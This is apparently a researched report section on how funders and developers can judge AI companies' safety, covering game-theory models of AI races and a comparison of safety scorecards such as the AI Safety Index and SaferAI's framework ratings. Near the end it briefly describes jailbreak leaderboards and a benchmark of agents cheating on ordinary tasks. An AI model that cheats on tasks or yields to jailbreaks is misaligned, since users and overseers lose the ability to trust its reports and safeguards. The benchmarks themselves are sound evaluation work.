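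Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when each piece of evidence adds information that the others don't already contain. Two scorecards based on the same published documents overlap too much for this. Suppose that 80 percent of careful developers and 50 percent of careless ones have good documents, and that each grader judges the documents correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. One high grade then has a likelihood ratio of 1.48 and raises a 50 percent belief that the developer is careful to 60 percent. A second high grade raises it only to 61 percent, but a funder who multiplied the two ratios would arrive at 69 percent.

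Even if a hundred such graders all agreed, they could not raise the belief above 62 percent. Their agreement would prove that the documents were good, but half of careless developers also have good documents. A second scorecard is more useful if its graders interview staff, test the models or obtain confidential records.

### Races in which developers choose how careful to be

A developer's caution can also depend on its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

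A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, a measure of hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

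Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so each team chooses that level of safety, capped at 1. More teams and more hostility therefore lead to fewer precautions.

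If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the two strongest teams. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team could draw level by choosing *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its expected payoff if it won. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ*/*e* is above 1. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum hostility (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has a 20 percent chance of working safely. With the same gap and hostility of 0.25, the chance is 80 percent.

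The next table uses the model with *μ* = 2, meaning capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

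Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it lets teams judge when cutting corners is worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. A team that knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever one of them is close behind, even if both are strong. This knowledge can lower the danger when hostility is low and capability matters little. For example, with two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

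This result concerns knowledge of capability, not safety. A developer can let auditors inspect its safeguards without telling rivals how far behind they are. But the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 do help competitors estimate that gap.

Whether that is dangerous depends partly on how much luck the race involves. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows a weaker competitor to win by luck. If two states have performance *k*₁ and *k*₂ after subtracting the performance lost to precautions, the first wins with probability *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 99 percent chance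 when *m* is 50.

In most of the cases examined, more decisive races were more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increased the chance of winning. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge was safer, because competitors who learned that they were far apart competed less. Early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, is therefore a safer time to reveal capabilities than the final stage of a close contest.

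Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the real gap might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a small gap and led the United States to prioritise its own satellite programme. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but the cases are too few and too different to test the model.

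Two extensions of the model make it more like the AI industry. In one, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, as they would if several companies were running dangerous models at once. Each competitor then gains less from its own care and takes fewer precautions. In the other, some states mind a disaster less than others, and a careful state lowers its precautions when it races a careless one. How a developer behaves while it has a comfortable lead may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when a reckless competitor is catching up.

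*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and they were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the data did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels. The experiment was also a game, so its results may not carry over to decisions made by company leaders.

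### Trust between competitors

Developers can agree to be careful without any of them leaving the race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make such cooperation rational.

In their model, each of two companies either develops AI responsibly or doesn't. Let *a* be a company's payoff if both are responsible, *b* its payoff if it alone is responsible, *c* its payoff if only the other one is, and *d* its payoff if neither is. A company that thinks the other will be responsible with probability *p* should be responsible itself when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

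For example, suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 7 and *d* = 3. The company should then be responsible if it is more than 50 percent confident that the other will be. If something raised *b* from 0 to 2, so that a company whose trust proved misplaced lost less, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. But if *c* were 11, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so more trust would not help. Regulation and liability can change these payoffs by penalizing carelessness, and Askell and colleagues think they are the most plausible reason why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety.

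A commitment that lapses when rivals fail to reciprocate, such as Anthropic's promise to match rivals if all of them are careful, limits the loss from misplaced trust. But it may make rivals trust the company less, since a promise that is easy to get out of is weaker evidence that the company will keep it. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, and that trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. They also acknowledge that real companies may be careless without intending to be, and that it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement. An auditor can help establish whether an agreement was broken, but can only partly help with unintended carelessness.

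Not everyone accepts that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a competitor's interest, because it increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government's help. In the pattern it describes, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader can gain by pausing alone because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. A rival that dismissed the danger would use the pause to overtake.

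### A rule for stepping aside

Armstrong and colleagues' way of valuing outcomes also gives a simple rule for deference. The numbers that follow are illustrative. A developer values its own safe success at 1, its rival's safe success at 0.9 and a disaster at 0. Without a race, the developer has a 0.80 chance of a safe outcome and its rival has a 0.90 chance.

If the developer steps aside, its expected payoff is 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the rival steps aside instead, the developer's expected payoff is 0.80. Now suppose that racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 0.70 if the developer wins and 0.80 if the rival wins, and that each is equally likely to win. The developer's expected payoff from racing is then 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.71.

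Stepping aside is better than racing by 0.10. Of that gain, 0.09 comes from ending the race and only 0.01 from leaving the work to the safer developer. The less safe developer would have gained almost as much if it had continued and its rival had stepped aside.

This makes it hard to settle who should give way. If the rival also values the other's safe success at 0.9, it scores 0.90 by continuing alone, 0.72 by stepping aside and about 0.715 by racing. Both would rather step aside than race, though the rival only barely, and the rival would much rather the other stepped aside. Each has a reason to wait for the other to step aside first, and the race continues while they wait.

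Hostility can reverse the decision, because stepping aside beats racing in this example only if the developer values the rival's safe success at more than 0.70. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a related rule for smaller choices. A competitor should trade safety for speed only if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it would lose if the other side won. If cutting corners lowers the chance of safety by 10 percent and raises the chance of winning by 25 percent, it is worthwhile only for a competitor that would lose more than 40 percent of the value by losing the race. Rivals with similar aims therefore have much less reason to cut corners than their competition might suggest.

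The developer also has to estimate how safe its rival is. Suppose it is 77 percent sure that the rival is careful, as in the audit example. Without a race, a careful rival has a 0.90 chance of a safe outcome and a careless one has a 0.60 chance. Stepping aside scores about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for racing if a race again lowers the rival's chance by 0.10. But the developer would need to be about 96 percent sure that the rival is careful to prefer stepping aside to developing AI without a rival.

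In this example, stepping aside would beat racing even if the developer were only 27 percent sure that its rival was careful. The figure is so low because the example has only two developers, so the race ends when one leaves. It is not a reason to defer to a company that is probably careless.

A third developer can change whether stepping aside pays. Suppose it has a 0.60 chance of a safe outcome while racing, and the first developer values its safe success at 0.9 too. The first developer can expect about 0.65 if all three race with equal odds, but 0.63 if it steps aside and the other two keep racing with equal odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. It also cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries. Most of those programmes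 were probably never close to the front, so a developer should count only the ones that could take its place.

The rule also accounts for the danger of concentrated power, which Altman has warned about, only in a single number, the 0.9 assigned to the rival's safe success. If that danger lowered the value to 0.6, racing would score higher than stepping aside. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams to reduce hostility and the number of competitors, but a merger also concentrates power. *The IAEA Solution* studies a different bargain between rivals, in which the one behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A developer that stepped aside would then keep some of the benefits but would depend on the leader to keep sharing.

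Finally, the rule treats a developer's choice as a one-time decision. In reality the developer would keep learning about its rival, and a pause would leave it able to act on bad news. The forum post *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that under certain conditions the trailing competitor should stop racing and credibly signal this to the leader. But the easier a pause is to reverse, the less reason the leader has to believe it will last.

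## How scorecards grade developers

A scorecard compares several developers and gives each a grade. How much the grade should change a funder's judgement depends on the evidence behind it. Some graders read what a company promises in its safety framework. Others count what it discloses, assess what it reports doing, or test how its models respond to dangerous requests. A company can score well on its documents but badly when its models are tested, and a reader can't tell from a letter or percentage alone which the grader examined.

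### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute mainly chose companies that had the most capable models, or had led in the past and were still investing heavily. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

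The Institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. They used system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives and news reports, all available by June 3, 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies seldom publish, including financial ties to the outsiders who test their models. Five companies answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

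Some of the evidence came from other graders. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, supplied the indicators for safety frameworks and its evidence on them. For technical safety research, the staff started with a list from another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, and added newer papers. Stanford University and other institutions produced the benchmark results.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers graded | Highest grade |
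|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Reported practice, such as tests for dangerous abilities and testing by outsiders | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Mostly outcomes, such as benchmark results and known incidents, plus privacy and military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written policy on finding, measuring, reducing and governing risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Published strategy and research, and reported controls on models used internally | D+ |
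| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and treatment of employees who raise concerns | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation | B+ |

The seven reviewers, outside experts in machine learning and AI governance, read the evidence and graded the domains they knew best, from A+ to F. The Institute did not tell them how much weight to give each indicator, so one reviewer could base a risk assessment grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on the company's own tests. The Institute turned the letters into numbers (4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A, down to 0 for F) and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

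Because the domains are weighted equally, the ten indicators on information sharing together count as much as the four on existential safety. A company that raised its information-sharing score from a D to a B would gain a third of a point overall without being any better prepared to control a more capable model. Someone deciding whether to defer to a developer would do better to ignore the overall grade and look at the domains relevant to that decision.

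Small differences in the overall grade also mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the Institute gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the accompanying text. Readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed, because the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who each gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The second would justify much less confidence.

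The companies scored lowest on existential safety. The Institute writes in its summary that no company exceeded a C−, although the best grade in its table is a D+. The reviewers graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found "no explicit safety strategy" even at those three. Arguing that "detection is not prevention", one reviewer criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

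The reviewers found other gaps at nearly every company. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the Index. Such a trial measures how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. This was poor practice, but the reviewers knew about it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

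Reviewers treated a lack of published information in different ways. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published little about how employees could raise concerns. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but they avoided an F in that category, partly because they had safety teams.

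The reviewers' harshest criticism of written policy was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. The panel's criticism concerns what the companies now promise, so it counts for less if a company was never likely to keep its older promise, as Williams and Freund believed of Anthropic.

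The Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty verifying what companies disclose and that its grades for current harms probably understate the problem. Benchmarks don't capture suicides that families attribute to chatbots, for example, or the effects of AI on schools. The Institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. It also says that its focus on documented practices may undervalue a company's safety culture, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes their grades less consistent. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business customers to use the Index to compare how vendors govern themselves, because the scores don't certify how safely a particular model will perform.

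### From a sentence in a framework to a percentage

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), grades only what companies have written in their safety frameworks. It covers the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers left out system cards and research papers, mainly because a paper may describe something a company did only once, and because large companies publish far more than small ones and would have had an advantage.

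The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the overall score, and criteria within an area have different weights. A framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, with firm commitments ("we will") scoring higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

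One criterion asks whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. A description of a scenario that the company won't tolerate is enough. Three companies' texts led to very different scores:

- Meta received 75 percent. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
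- xAI received 50 percent. It gives a figure for deliberate misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain attacks, but sets no limit for loss of control.
- Google DeepMind received 10 percent. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it explicitly declines to set such a limit for models that pursue the wrong goals.

Meta's 75 percent has little effect on its overall score. A neighbouring criterion is whether a company sets a limit that combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10 percent on that, and almost none explained how it had chosen its limits. With these criteria included, Meta scored 22 percent for setting a risk tolerance, still the highest of the 12 companies. It scored 27 percent for risk analysis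 as a whole and 21 percent overall.

Stelling and colleagues published all 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. A reader who thinks Meta's list of outcomes deserves only 50 percent can find the passage, change the score and recalculate. Readers can't do this with the AI Safety Index, because the grades behind it are confidential.

Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could promise far more than they do by copying existing practices. However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers. Companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

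A company that adopted the best available practices would score 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20 percent, but only 39 percent on risk analysis, where the median is 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy banks' use of risk committees and internal auditors, but that some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If so, a low score on governance is better evidence of carelessness than a low score on risk analysis, because the company had an example to follow.

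Two results matter especially to anyone thinking of relying on a rival. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

The study also recorded how frameworks changed. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed several commitments from what it "would" do to what it "may" do, and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety arguments as new evidence arrived, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both companies lost marks. A company can weaken its text while improving its practices, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened when the company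 doesn't explain the revision.

The graders acknowledge that scoring companies on what they write has limits. Scores may be too low for a careful company with a brief framework and too high for a company that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. The criteria also reward having a process, whatever its quality. A company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything wrong. Two reasonable graders could also disagree on whether a vague sentence deserves 25 or 50 percent.

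The results also become outdated quickly. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause commitment that the company removed in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Standards that move with competitors

Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta measure the danger of the companies' models, or the safeguards those models need, against what competitors do. The usual term is *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a model adds to existing risk.

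Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular attack. If a competitor has already released a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's model can't be the unique cause, however dangerous it is. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, and its third framework lets it justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. The previous version had no such provision, and Google DeepMind lost marks for the change. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, and the similar one in Anthropic's older policy, apply the same reasoning to safeguards.

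This reasoning makes some sense for a single decision. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more source may do little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

This reasoning becomes a problem when many companies apply it in turn. Suppose each company accepts any model that is no more than 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. After ten releases at that limit, the newest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest model at the start, even though every company had followed its rule. A fixed limit on risk would eventually have stopped the increase. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for the others.

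GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that the practice of judging risk against competitors needs closer scrutiny, and notes that some companies that use it give no detailed justification. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index made a similar complaint, and thought that provisions allowing the practice created an incentive for a collective race to the bottom.

Relative standards also make a framework harder to use as evidence about a rival. To predict which safeguards the rival would keep in two years, a developer would also have to predict what every other leading company will do. Two companies with identically worded frameworks could behave differently if they disagreed about how dangerous a third company's model was.

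### Points for actions and for disclosure

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman (2025). He drew up a weighted list of actions he thinks AI companies should take to avert extreme risks, and scored seven companies on how fully each had carried them out. Under "planning", for example, companies should prepare in case dangerous abilities appear soon and safety proves difficult. The highest score was 26 percent. Under "risk info sharing", they should share information about incidents, risks and what their models can do, but keep some capabilities research private. The highest score was 35 percent.

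A single grader avoids the inconsistency of a panel whose members each use their own weights, but the result depends heavily on that person's view of what matters. For instance, a funder who thinks companies should publish their capabilities research would disagree with part of the list itself. The site was last updated on September 15, 2025, so its scores reflect one informed critic's view of the companies at that time and don't account for the changes companies made to their frameworks in 2026.

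The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers run with colleagues elsewhere, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

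The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Six of the 13 scored companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, did not, so the researchers gathered public information about them with the help of AI agents and checked what the agents found. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies that disclosed little. The added companies don't account for the whole fall, since six companies that appeared in both editions lost between 2 and 37 points. Some disclosures also stopped. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy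 it used for training, but not in 2025.

Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the groups on a model's risks and the measures against them, though a few others cover related matters such as whistleblower protection. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing how it protects its model from theft. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that the company is open, but weak evidence about how it would handle a dangerous model.

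The Index is more useful for showing what outsiders can check. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published the results of their risk tests but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a test because it had the right ability or habit, or because it had seen the questions before.

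The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. They also acknowledge that scores depend a lot on effort, because companies that wrote their own reports and took part more fully did better. A low score can therefore mean that a company is hiding something or that it did not submit a report.

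### Newer scorecards that test the models

Three scorecards from the second half of 2026 grade models' behaviour rather than company policy. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It wanted to know how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of two models withstood the tests, while those of the other two failed at a cost of less than $300 each.

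The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers many more models, with 78 reports and 17 benchmarks by late 2026. Its benchmark for chemical and biological weapons measures the chance that a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, succeeds in one attempt. Another benchmark measures how often a model working as an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

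A success rate for one attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, had a rate of 5.7 percent for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 69 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the attacker's account before the twentieth, but the difference between 5.7 and 69 percent is large enough to matter. FAR.AI's measure of cost better reflects what a determined attacker faces.

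A model could also score well on safeguards by refusing almost everything, including a chemistry teacher's harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around their safeguards. Artificial Analysis, best known for ranking models by ability, calls the index a first step.

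Anyone can check the results of a public evaluation, but its questions may end up in developers' training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust that it chose them well.

Results like these are harder for a company to improve through careful wording than a safety framework grade, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the company would delay a profitable release.

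## Whether the scorecards agree, and what they miss

Four scorecards grade overlapping sets of developers on safety or openness, and their rankings are similar but not identical. The table lists the companies that appear in at least two scorecards. The last column gives each company's position in Wan and colleagues' list of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
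|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 4th |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 7th |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the last column) | 2.01 | 20% | 21% | 5th |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 9th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – | – | 10th |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | Joint last |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 1% | 8th |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | – | 11th |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 3% | – |
| Amazon | – | 18% | – | 6th |

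Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of companies both graders cover and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks among those companies. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The Safety Index and SaferAI both cover five companies, and only Meta's and Google DeepMind's ranks differ, by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

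| Pair of scorecards | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.94 |
| Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Lab Watch and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.83 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.81 |
| Safety Index and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 6 | 0.54 |

These correlations are unreliable because they cover so few companies. Two graders who ranked six companies at random would reach a correlation of 0.54 or more about 15 percent of the time. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind two more percentage points, its correlation with the Safety Index would have been 1.00 instead of 0.90. The previous edition of the Safety Index, from December 2025, is closer in time to SaferAI's study, but it ranked xAI above Meta, which lowers the correlation to 0.70.

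### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

The two highest correlations are between scorecards that share material, because the Future of Life Institute drew on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch for its Index. This overlap affects only two of the Index's six domains, so it can't explain all of the agreement. But the graders also read many of the same company documents, so a system card that exaggerates how thoroughly a company tested a model could mislead all of them.

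The graders also share assumptions. All three safety scorecards give credit for work on a few familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute reports that one of its own reviewers criticised companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities". Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies in their study scored 10 percent or less on having a process to discover new kinds of risk. If the next serious harm comes from a danger that nobody tests for, the company at the top of every scorecard may be no better prepared than the one at the bottom.

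Mistral, which came last in the Safety Index, accuses the Institute of a different bias. It told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair for indicators such as protecting a model's safeguards from retraining, because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. It is weaker for governance and safety frameworks, where Mistral also received an F. A company with open models can still publish a framework, and Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one.

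Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers a partial check. Developers with open flagship models scored higher on average than the others, so its graders did not penalise openness. Mistral still came 11th of 13, but it declined to write its own report for the index, so its low scores on both scorecards may partly reflect the same reluctance to answer questions.

### Large gaps and small ones

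The Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest. In the Safety Index, Google DeepMind placed third, 0.69 points ahead of Meta in fourth. In AI Lab Watch, the third company scored 17 percent and the fourth 5 percent. SaferAI does not show the same gap, because it graded only the text of safety frameworks and found Google DeepMind's slightly weaker than Meta's. In the Transparency Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs finished ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

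The gaps within the leading group are smaller. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in the Safety Index, and OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. Without the reviewers' individual grades, outsiders can't calculate how much of these gaps is due to chance. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the true value by 0.7 points, about two steps on the letter scale. If their errors are independent, two equally good companies would typically end up about 0.2 points apart. Chance could then explain the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would be far too large.

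Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point in SaferAI's study. Reasonable graders could disagree about whether a company should get 25 or 50 percent on a criterion, and on one of average weight, the higher grade adds about 0.4 points to the company's total. Three such judgements could therefore reverse the order.

All four scorecards rank Anthropic above OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they split evenly on which of those two comes next. Anthropic's consistent lead is some evidence that it documents more than the other two. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on some indicators where OpenAI did not. The reverse was true only for rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems and for rules on keeping and deleting data.

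The scorecards support the broad claim that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show more evidence of careful practice than xAI or DeepSeek. A funder could reasonably use them to ask a low-scoring company for more evidence before giving it a grant. They are much less useful for decisions about deference, because a leading developer considering whether to step aside will usually be comparing itself with another leader, and the differences between leaders are the smallest and least certain.

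### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI dropped from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index, and Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. The table shows each company's scores in the last three editions and whether it answered the survey in the last two.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered in December 2025 | Answered in July 2026 |
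|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
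| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – | No |

The change in rank exaggerates Meta's improvement. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta would have risen to fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because every company just above or below it lost points. The fall in xAI's score was larger, at 0.52 points.

The Institute added two indicators to the July edition, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Both belong to the domain of current harms, and they don't explain why xAI's and Meta's ranks changed. xAI's grade in that domain stayed at F, and Meta's fell from D+ to D−, so Meta's improvement came from other domains.

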